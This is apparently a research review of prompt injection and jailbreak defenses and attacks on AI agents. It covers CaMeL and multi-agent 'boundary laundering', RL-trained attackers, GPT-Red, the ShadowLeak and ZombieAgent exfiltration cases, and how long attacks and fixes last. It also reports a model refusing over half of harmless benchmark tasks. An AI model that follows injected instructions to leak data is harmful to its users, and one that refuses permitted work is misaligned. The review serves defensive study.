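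Many tasks also need a value from an untrusted source. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill. A policy that forbids this protects the user from forged bills but also blocks legitimate payments. In the AutoDojo suites, 36 of the 57 user tasks require the agent to take at least one detail from outside content.

An attacker can also influence which part of a program runs. If the program notifies Julie about urgent messages and archives the rest, the text of a message can determine whether she is notified or the message is archived. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because the program already contained both actions.

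CaMeL also has software faults. Garby and colleagues (2026) found that its interpreter sometimes labels a value as trusted even though the value depends on an untrusted condition, and that information can leak when CaMeL retries a program after a policy has blocked it. These faults differ from a model's openness to persuasion because a programmer can correct them without anticipating every wording an attacker might try.

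### When one agent gives instructions to another

The guarantee can also fail when a system grows to include several agents. Many products now use a main agent that delegates work to specialized ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. In the applicant database, they had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

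The database agent and the main agent both followed their original plans. But the main agent then put the summary, including the planted text, into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the main agent writes as its user's request. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore treated the attacker's text as trusted and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

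The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that any system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if its agents can include tool results in the instructions they send each other. This is true even if every agent has the property individually.

Multi-CaMeL gives each call between agents two separate channels, one for instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and one for data, which that model never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

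The test used five models and a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent used boundary laundering.

The 0.2% probably understates the danger, because the benchmark's attacks are not designed to cross from one agent to another, and an attacker who knew about the weakness would try to exploit it. The 0.0% is also weak evidence on its own, since GPT-5.5 had the same score with no defense. Multi-CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because it covers attacks nobody has tried yet, provided the interpreter has no gaps.

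### Progent and output filtering

Progent sets less strict limits. A helper model reads the user's task and writes a policy listing the permitted tool calls, and a rule-based program checks each call against that policy. If the user only asked for a summary, the policy should not permit payments, so the program would block one however the injection is worded.

Unlike CaMeL, Progent lets the main agent read untrusted text and change its plans. The helper model updates the policy during the task, so part of the protection depends on a model's judgment. An attack can succeed if it uses a tool the policy already allows or if the helper writes a policy that is too permissive. The AutoDojo attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini and at most 4.6% on the other four models. These results cover only attacks with a small budget. The 2025 test with the stronger attacker didn't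 include Progent or any other system-level defense.

Output filtering is simpler still. In the test by Deep and colleagues, a program outside the model blocked any response that contained part of the system prompt. This check is a text comparison, so persuasion cannot change its result. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so the reported total may be for each of the two configurations that included the filter.

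But the test could hardly have found a failure, because it scored leaks with nearly the same check that the filter performs. The scoring program searched the response for the secrets, the chatbot's name or seven consecutive words of the system prompt. If the model had revealed a secret in an altered form, such as a translation or a code, both the filter and the scoring program would have missed it. The result shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, which is useful for passwords and access keys, but it doesn't show that the secrets were safe. A filter on responses also does nothing to stop an agent from making a payment.

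### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's main limitation is that the privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If an email's real request turns out to be in an attachment, an ordinary agent can open the attachment, but CaMeL can't unless the program already provides for it.

In the AutoDojo test, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 26.3% on GPT-4o-mini and from 77.2% to 52.6% on GPT-5.4-mini. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses with stronger models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Using CaMeL on each agent led to an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL led to a further loss of 3.2 points on average, and less than one point for those two models. However, the researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, which would have blocked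 more actions.

The published figures for what operators lose by using CaMeL can therefore go out of date even if its guarantee doesn't. A figure from 2025 may overstate the loss with a current model, because newer models are better at planning ahead.

Old benchmarks can also distort measurements of how often models refuse harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks when Peters-Gill and colleagues ran them without any attack. They suspect that the model associates the well-known test environment with prompt injection. If so, it would refuse less often in real use.

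Progent reduced task completion much less in the AutoDojo test, by 4 to 11 points depending on the model. But most tasks there are short and predictable, so Ma and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended shopping, coding and household tasks. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of those tasks, down from 46.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 1.7%, down from 36.7%. They didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn, because it needs detailed policies for each set of tools, but they cite results from the benchmark's creators. With CaMeL, no model completed any tasks and the ASR was zero, the same result as an agent that takes no actions.

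ROPE did better on AgentDyn. It traces each sensitive value in a tool call to its source and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content rather than the user. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini still completed 43.3% of the tasks, and the adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. ROPE reduced task completion more on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE and AutoDojo, so ROPE too still needs a test by an outside team with a larger budget.

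## Does a stronger attacker break a newer model again?

Yes. In the most direct test so far, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three older Gemini models, but an attacker built on Argon succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. Newer models generally resist the same attacker better than older ones, but an unchanged model's resistance score can fall when a better attacker appears.

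### One hundred unrelated tool calls

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their test so they could vary the attacker and the target separately. They had Gemini invent 249 tools in 53 areas, such as email, recipes and thermostats, and built 100 scenarios from them. In each scenario, the user's task takes several tool calls, and each call after the first needs a result from an earlier one. The attacker's goal is a single call to a tool from an unrelated area, like the blood pressure reading in the tutoring example. They put the attacker's text in the result of the last tool call for the user's task and examine only what the target does next.

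A program scores that next step from 0 to 1. Calling the wrong tool, or no tool, scores 0. Calling the right tool scores 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 is split among the details the attacker wants filled in. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to log two blood pressure values and a heart rate, and the agent gets only the heart rate wrong. Each correct value adds 0.2, and the wrong heart rate still adds 0.02 for being included, so the score is 0.82. The attack fails, because success requires a score above 0.99. Since the scoring rule is fixed, changes of judge can't explain the differences between models.

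The attacker is a group of 16 copies of one model that work in parallel and share notes. Each copy can try 20 texts on the target, for a total budget of 320 queries, but the main comparison counts only the first 150. All the attackers start with the same list of strategies, and none can see the target's private reasoning.

### Four attackers and seven targets

The table gives each target's attack resistance rate (ARR). The first four columns of figures are for 150 queries, and the last is for the full budget.

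| Target | 3.6 Flash attacks | 3.7 Flash attacks | 3.8 Flash attacks | Argon attacks | Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
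| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Resistance to the oldest attacker rose from 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 100% for Argon, while resistance to the newest rose from 3% to 87%. Argon was the most resistant target against every attacker.

The change from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash is less clear. The newer model did slightly worse against the two oldest attackers and slightly better against the other two. These differences could be due to chance. When the team repeated the 3.8 Flash attack on 3.6 Flash, the ARR was 17% instead of 11%.

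Argon was also less secure than its perfect scores suggest. An attack that fails in all 100 scenarios could still have a true success rate as high as 3%. In a repeat of the test, the 3.8 Flash attacker broke about 1% of the scenarios on Argon. Two attackers with public weights, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each broke about 3%. When the 3.8 Flash attacker could read Argon's reasoning, it broke 8%.

The results for 3.8 Flash show that a finding can go out of date even when the model doesn't change. A tester who used 3.7 Flash as the attacker would have reported 77% resistance. With Argon as the attacker, resistance is 34%, or 10% with the full budget.

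When Argon attacked itself, it would probably have broken more scenarios with a larger query budget. It broke 13 with the first 150 queries and 21 more with the next 170. The later queries were more productive, probably because the copies had learned from earlier failures.

### What makes a better attacker?

A newer model isn't always a much better attacker. The seven targets' average resistance was about 42% against both 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, 39% against 3.8 Flash and 23% against Argon. Argon might have an advantage when it attacks itself, but it was also the strongest attacker against the other six targets.

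Kurakin and colleagues report that Argon gave up on unpromising ideas sooner than the other attackers and was better at making the unrelated action look like part of the user's task. They also compared five attackers' prompt injection ability with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Argon was the strongest attacker and had by far the highest score, 87%. Among the others, the scores matched prompt injection ability less closely. GLM-5.3 scored 54% and Kimi K3 32%, but they were about equally good at prompt injection.

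A strong attacker also depends less on known tricks. The next table shows how well 3.8 Flash resists when the attacker starts with the list of strategies, when it starts without the list, and when it starts without the list but records what works from one scenario to the next.

| Attacker | With the list | Without a list | Builds its own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 91% | 61% |
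| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 35% | 5% |

Without the list, the weaker attacker was much less successful, but Argon was hardly affected. Keeping known strategies secret would therefore do little to stop an attacker as strong as Argon. When Argon could build its own list, it broke 95% of the scenarios. This experiment used only 3.8 Flash as the target, so Argon's own 87% might also be lower against an attacker that learns during the test.

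### Without the product's defenses

These figures describe the Gemini models alone, because the team switched off Google's filters and other protections outside the model. The goals were harmless, so the models might have resisted harmful ones better. Harmless goals can still pose some danger, because routine tasks such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals can together make a ransomware attack.

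The comparison between generations also covers only one developer, because the three other targets appear in one version each. Progress may be less regular at other developers. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% on the small GPT-5 Nano. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 tests left out some of the attacks used on Nano, so this ranking is rough.

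In a small trial, Kurakin and colleagues ran two attackers on 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's product defenses switched on. The public tool Prompt Siren broke two scenarios. Their own attacker, which used GLM-5.3 as the attacking model, broke six with at most 25 queries each. A gap this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, so the trial doesn't establish which tool is better.

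GLM-5.3 had broken about 89% of the harmless-goal scenarios on the same target without those defenses. The defenses probably account for part of the difference, but the scenarios, goals and budget changed too.

### Older attack methods against larger models

Attack methods go out of date as well. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr compared two methods first developed for jailbreaks. GCG uses the model's weights to calculate changes to a text piece by piece, and the result often looks like gibberish. TAP repeatedly rewrites its most promising texts and needs only the target's replies. On 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals, GCG succeeded about 24% of the time against the small model Qwen3-4B, and TAP about 45%.

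OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their leading models, so an attacker can't run GCG on them directly. The researchers therefore took GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The success rate was 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models, but below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since the texts still worked on Qwen models up to about 60 times larger, size alone can't explain why they failed on the others. Differences in training and design between model families probably matter more.

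This work shows that texts made on one small model rarely work on another company's models. Kurakin and colleagues cite it as evidence that such methods are less effective on larger and more recent models, but it doesn't show that GCG would fail if somebody could run it on GPT-5 itself.

TAP can improve without any change to the method, because the attacker can use a better model to write the texts. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-5 Mini as the writer, the success rate of texts designed to work across many tasks rose from 10.7% to 45.2% on Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% on GPT-5. The gain was smaller, a factor of at most 1.6, when TAP wrote a separate text for each task.

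The 4.7% figure understates what a persistent attacker could do, because the attack texts worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs over repeated runs. Blunt commands often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5, where the successful texts looked more like ordinary business documents.

### Retraining an old attacker

Another approach is to train a model to attack. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model by rewarding it whenever one of its injections worked. Their method, RL-Hammer, succeeded on 72 of 100 test goals against GPT-5, while the ready-made attacks succeeded on none.

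The attackers trained against older models did not work well on newer ones. One trained against GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time on that model but only 1% of the time on GPT-5. The attacker trained against GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time on GPT-4o. A saved attacker can therefore be nearly useless against the next model even if the training method still works.

A year later, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, used the same method to train new attackers on the same benchmark. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, one version of OpenAI's mid-2026 model, the success rate was 36%, half the rate Wen and colleagues had found for GPT-5. The size of the decline is uncertain because Luna may not be GPT-5's direct successor and the training setup differed slightly. The method still worked on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model with public weights, where the best attacker reached 97%.

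Shilov and colleagues then gave GPT-OSS-20B their own defense, which limits how much parts of the model attend to outside text. With this defense, the best RL-Hammer attacker succeeded only 10% of the time. An attacker with access to the model's weights could still break half of the test cases, but needed about three times as much computing power as without the defense.

The attacker trained directly against this defense succeeded less often (3%) than one trained against a different defense (10%), probably because it had too few successes during training to learn from. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the attacker's training failed, not that the target is secure.

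*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change in training let an attacker break two models that had resisted earlier attacks. On AgentDyn's 560 test cases, RL-Hammer and a similar method, PISmith, never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna or the more resistant GPT-5.6 Terra, even with ten attempts per case. The researchers then trained a PISmith attacker on easier targets first, so that it had some successes to learn from at every stage. They kept the same small attacker model, learning method and training tasks. Within ten attempts, the new attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra.

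Luna's resistance over ten attempts was either 100% or about 6%, depending on how the researchers trained the attacker. The attacker has only four billion parameters, so a strong attacker doesn't have to be a leading general-purpose model like Argon.

This attacker also worked on newer models. Without further training, it succeeded in 47.3% of the cases on GPT-6 Luna, where a fixed attack never worked. When Yin and colleagues trained it further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate on that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The same attacker still succeeded in 73.9% of the cases on the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had reported was better at resisting injections.

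The GPT-4o attacker failed almost completely on a newer model, while these attackers lost much less of their effectiveness, possibly because they had learned on more resistant targets. In the public Arena competition, too, attacks that had broken the most resistant models transferred best.

### Training the defender against the attacker

A developer can run this process before an outsider does, and train its next model to resist the attacks it finds. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI trained a copy of GPT-5.5 as an attacker alongside several defending models. The defenders earned a reward only if they resisted the attack and completed the user's task. Whenever they learned to resist one kind of attack, the attacker had to find another. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent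 production models.

In smaller experiments, defenders trained alongside an attacker that was also learning improved faster and ended up more resistant than defenders trained against an attacker that never changed. Later versions of the attacker were also better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the model it had trained against.

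The finished attacker, GPT-Red, found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Some of those models could have looked safe in a much weaker test. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), a simple automated attacker limited to five queries per task and template failed in all 50 runs against GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that its attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of Arena-style scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

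OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning succeeded 94.8% of the time on GPT-5.1 but 4.1% of the time on GPT-5.6. In the Arena-style scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results are impressive, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The test therefore resembles 3.8 Flash attacking Argon, where the newer model also did extremely well. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 during the test, but an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

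Wallace and colleagues checked whether the training also helped against unfamiliar attacks. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The training also excluded some datasets and all tasks in which an agent writes software. Resistance in these tests rose to between just over 50% and 89%. The model had therefore done more than memorize known attacks, but some unfamiliar ones still worked.

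The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained comes closest to the harder test, and it often succeeded. They tested Luna and Terra with medium reasoning effort on a different benchmark, while OpenAI's 0.05% is for Sol, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. But Yin and colleagues' results show that low success rates for GPT-Red don't guarantee low rates for a new attacker. Wallace and colleagues themselves write that robustness "remains far from solved".

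### Are defenders keeping pace?

Google's newest models have roughly kept pace with attackers of their own generation. When each Gemini model attacked itself with 150 queries, resistance was 17% for 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7 Flash, 73% for 3.8 Flash and 87% for Argon. If attackers were improving faster than defenders, these figures should tend to fall, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

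A developer also has some advantages over outside attackers. It can test a model before release and keep its best attacker private, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Safety training can make public models refuse to write attacks. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini as TAP's attacker, about 47% of the unsuccessful searches ended in a refusal or empty text. Changing the instructions and scoring roughly halved that share, so refusals slow attackers down but don't stop them. Yin and colleagues needed only a small open-weight model and ordinary access to their targets.

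A better attacker threatens every model still in use, but training against an attacker protects only the models that receive that training. If an operator had stayed with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model's resistance would have fallen from 73% against an attacker of its own generation to 34% against Argon.

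## How long do attacks, fixes and benchmarks last?

The known lifetimes of attacks, fixes and benchmarks range from zero to more than a year. No published study seems to estimate a half-life, the time it takes for half of a group of attacks to stop working. A few research teams have retested the same jailbreaks on successive versions of a model, and most of those jailbreaks stopped working at the same time, when the developer updated the model. The best-documented fix to a deployed product lasted less than five months before somebody found a way around it.

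### What it takes to measure a lifetime

To measure how long a finding lasts, researchers need a start date, repeated tests and an end point. An attack's lifetime could start on the day somebody first got it to work or the day they published it. It could end when the attack's success rate drops below half the rate it still achieves on its original target. A fix's lifetime starts when the developer deploys it and ends with the first bypass that stays within a stated attack budget, and a benchmark's lifetime ends when it saturates.

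Nobody tests every day, so the end point falls somewhere between two tests. Suppose an attack appears on day t₀, works for the last time in a test on day t₁, and fails in the next test on day t₂. Its lifetime L is then in this range:

t₁ − t₀ ≤ L ≤ t₂ − t₀

An attack that still works has no end date (t₂), so its record gives only a minimum lifetime. Leaving these attacks out makes lifetimes look shorter than they are. In a hypothetical example, researchers follow ten attacks for a year. Two stop working in month 3, two stop in month 9, and three still work at the end. Nobody retests the other three after month 6.

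The four attacks that are known to have failed lasted six months on average. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, also counts the other six for as long as somebody was testing them. It multiplies the shares that survived each date on which attacks failed:

(1 − 2/10) × (1 − 2/5) = 0.48

The second factor covers only five attacks because two had already failed and three had dropped out. By this estimate, slightly less than half of attacks survive past month 9, so the half-life is nine months, not six.

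That estimate assumes that the three attacks nobody retested are like the others. The half-life is about six months if all three stopped working just after month 6, and more than a year if all three still work. Gaps like this are probably common, since researchers have little reason to retest an attack that everyone believes no longer works, or to publish the result if it fails. An attack that fails on one model can still work on a later one. GPTFuzz, for example, worked far better on the small Llama 3.1 model than on its Llama 2 predecessor.

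Some researchers warn that their results will age. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), for example, describes its attack results as a snapshot that model updates may overtake. But without a later retest, such a warning doesn't show how long the results held.

### Jailbreak prompts that circulated in 2023

In 2023, people were sharing jailbreak prompts online in places such as Discord and the website FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tested such prompts on the March, June and November versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the major communities worked about equally well on the first two versions but stopped working on the November version. Most prompts from smaller communities followed the same pattern, although three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version.

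Counting from the March version, the typical prompt stopped working after 104 to 250 days. This lifetime is approximate because the dates are those of the model versions, and people wrote the prompts at different times.

The November version refused the old prompts even when Shen and colleagues combined them with a harmless question, such as the sum of 1 and 1. Harmful questions without a jailbreak succeeded about as often as before. OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognized the prompts, like the training of Model 2 in the "marmalade" example, rather than making the model more cautious in general. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) also found that hand-written jailbreaks became less effective over the same three versions.

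*JailbreakRadar* (2024) comes closest to measuring how long attacks last. It reran the same attacks every two weeks in early 2024. On February 16, every attack on GPT-3.5 except PAIR became less effective, around the time OpenAI moved to a new version of the model. Hand-written attacks, and most of those that disguise the request, largely stopped working. After that, success rates changed only slightly, and those changes may have come from smaller updates that OpenAI didn't announce.

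These attacks failed together at one update and changed little between updates, so a half-life describes them badly. A half-life suits things that fail independently and at a steady rate, like radioactive atoms. An open-weight model that nobody updates stays vulnerable to the same attack indefinitely. Counting the updates an attack survives may therefore be more informative than counting the months.

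### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

A developer can fix a reported attack on a product without waiting for a new model. The security firm Radware found a prompt injection in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and the user's connected accounts. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent send private data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything. Radware (2025) named the attack ShadowLeak and announced it on September 18, 2025.

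Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw to OpenAI on June 18, and OpenAI told the firm of a fix on September 3, eleven weeks later, according to a press release carried by CIO Influence. Thailand's national cybersecurity team dates the fix itself to early August, about seven weeks after the report (ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025)).

Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026) reports that the fix for ShadowLeak let ChatGPT open a web address only exactly as it had received it, so the agent could no longer add the user's data to it. Radware then found a way to get data out through addresses that the agent didn't need to change. According to the article, this took only "modest effort" and effectively revived ShadowLeak.

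Radware (2026) announced the new attack, ZombieAgent, on January 8, 2026. It could also save the attacker's rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory, where they affected later conversations without another email (eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*). OpenAI's second fix limited which links from emails the agent may open, with an exception for well-known public ones (Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*).

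The first fix was in place by early August or early September, and OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, dates the second to December 2025. If that date is right, the first fix lasted less than five months, and possibly much less, because Radware must have found the bypass before OpenAI closed it. The two announcements came 112 days apart, but that gap doesn't measure how long the first fix lasted.

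Both fixes blocked ways for data to leave, but neither would stop the model from following instructions in an email. An attacker who finds another way to get data out can therefore use the same weakness again.

### Faster fixes in 2025 and 2026

Developers sometimes respond much faster. In 2025, CAISI reported flaws in an OpenAI agent that an attacker could exploit about half of the time by combining ordinary software vulnerabilities with weaknesses in the model. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The speed of a fix doesn't show how long it will keep working, though.

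A jailbreak led to a much larger disruption in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

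Access returned on July 1 with a new classifier that screens requests and responses. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

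The 99% figure covers only one technique. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in its leaderboard, published on July 29, but it used other attacks, so its result doesn't show how long this fix held either. Anthropic also reports that a later version, Fable 5.1, mistakenly blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes more attacks on agents, which four teams published within about ten days that month. One of the teams, Manifold Security, showed that other browser extensions could hijack Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and have it read the user's email, documents and calendar. The assistant waited for a click before it started certain built-in tasks, but didn't check that the click came from the user. Manifold rated the flaw critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking.

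This is an ordinary software bug, so a correct check would permanently stop the attack. The ten days show how often researchers publish such findings, but not how long each flaw had been open to attack.

### Benchmarks that didn't last

Benchmarks of models' hacking ability also go out of date, sometimes immediately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. Its hardest range so far imitates a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reported on December 2, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten it in the first round of tests.

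An earlier range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, lasted somewhat longer. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven.

Models had solved most of OpenAI's original set of hacking challenges, so the company chose 63 new ones that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, three versions later, scored 96.7% on them. Tasks chosen because one model fails them may be easy for its successors.

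### The intervals side by side

In this table, "measured" means that the interval comes from dated tests or events. "Inferred" means that at least one end of the interval is based on a publication or release date, or on the latest date by which something must have happened. The rows on AIR and AgentDojo use results from earlier sections.

| Finding | From → to | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
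| Attack: shared jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5 | March 2023 version → between the June and November versions | 104 to 250 days | Measured, by model version |
| Attack: AIR jailbreak | Published October 2024 → still worked on GPT-5.1, released November 2025 | At least 13 months | Inferred |
| Report to fix: OpenAI agent flaws | 2025 | One business day | Measured |
| Report to fix: ShadowLeak | June 18 → early August 2025 | About 7 weeks | Measured |
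| Fix to bypass: ShadowLeak | Early August → December 2025 at the latest | Less than 5 months | Inferred |
| Suspension to fix: Claude Fable 5 | June 12 → July 1, 2026 | 19 days | Measured |
| Benchmark: AgentDojo's fixed attacks | Published 2024 → saturated fall 2025 | About 1 to 2 years | Inferred |
| Benchmark: OpenAI's hacking challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex → GPT-5.6 Sol | Three model versions | Measured, without a start date |
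| Benchmark: AISI's hardest range | First round of tests | None | Measured |

An average of these intervals would mean very little, because they measure different things and are not a random sample. Bypassed fixes get reported more often than fixes that hold for years, so published cases make fixes look short-lived. But criminals who find a bypass have no reason to announce it, so some fixes that seem to hold may already have failed.

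### How many hours does it take to break a model?

Dates also don't show how hard anyone tried to break a system. AISI records how much working time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, this time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

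The increase is about fortyfold, but the two tests measured different kinds of work. An attack that was already public worked on the first system, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it. AISI's experts had to develop a new attack for the second system.

The choice of systems matters too, because AISI doesn't name them and the differences at any one time are large. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave approximate times in his talk:

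| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from two providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |

If the two systems in the first row came from different providers, part of the fortyfold difference between them might not be due to progress over time. According to the page for Davies's talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies calls working time a "pretty rough metric".

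Like Davies, AISI attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. The last row of the table shows how much safeguards can matter within one model. In the 2025 agent competition, scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097), about as little as in the later Arena competition.

### AISI's results in 2026

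AISI's list of publications up to November 2026 contains no second Trends Report, so the newer figures come from tests of single models. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 on April 23. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks for agents. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the update stopped the jailbreak.

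AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attacks and fixes on GPT-5.6. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects further testing to uncover similar ones.

The 6 hours for GPT-5.5 can't be compared with the 7 hours of 2025, because the 2025 test concerned biology and the GPT-5.5 test concerned hacking. In the GPT-5.6 tests, AISI's experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see its verdicts as they worked, which real attackers can't do.

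Automation also makes working time harder to interpret. In one 2026 test, AISI used its own program to send thousands of prompts to a model until it complied (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). In February, AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, an expert may need fewer hours to break the next model even if its safeguards are better. The cost of computing power, which FAR.AI estimated in dollars, would then be a useful second measure.

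OpenAI also used automated attacks to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards. Its best universal jailbreak at first let the model complete 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks, and none after further repairs. With the blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the same jailbreak and 83.6% without a jailbreak. So the protection depended heavily on the filters around the model, and the old attack could become useful again if somebody found a way past them.

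OpenAI put more work into the model itself for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reran earlier jailbreaks on the new model and searched for new ones. Readers would need dated results for each old jailbreak, rather than an overall refusal rate, to tell which ones the update stopped.

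## What should researchers publish, and when?

Researchers can usually publish an attack's method, results and test conditions once the affected developers have had a month or two to respond. Working attack texts call for more caution, because some of the models they work on will never get a fix. But if researchers withhold too much, nobody can check whether a defense still holds on the next model.

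### Does a short life make an attack safe to publish?

The case for publishing quickly is that attacks soon stop working. Most of the jailbreak prompts that circulated in 2023 failed after a single update, and the Arena's saved attacks now rarely work on the most resistant models. Publishing an attack that will soon be useless does little lasting harm, and it warns users and gives every developer a test case at the same time.

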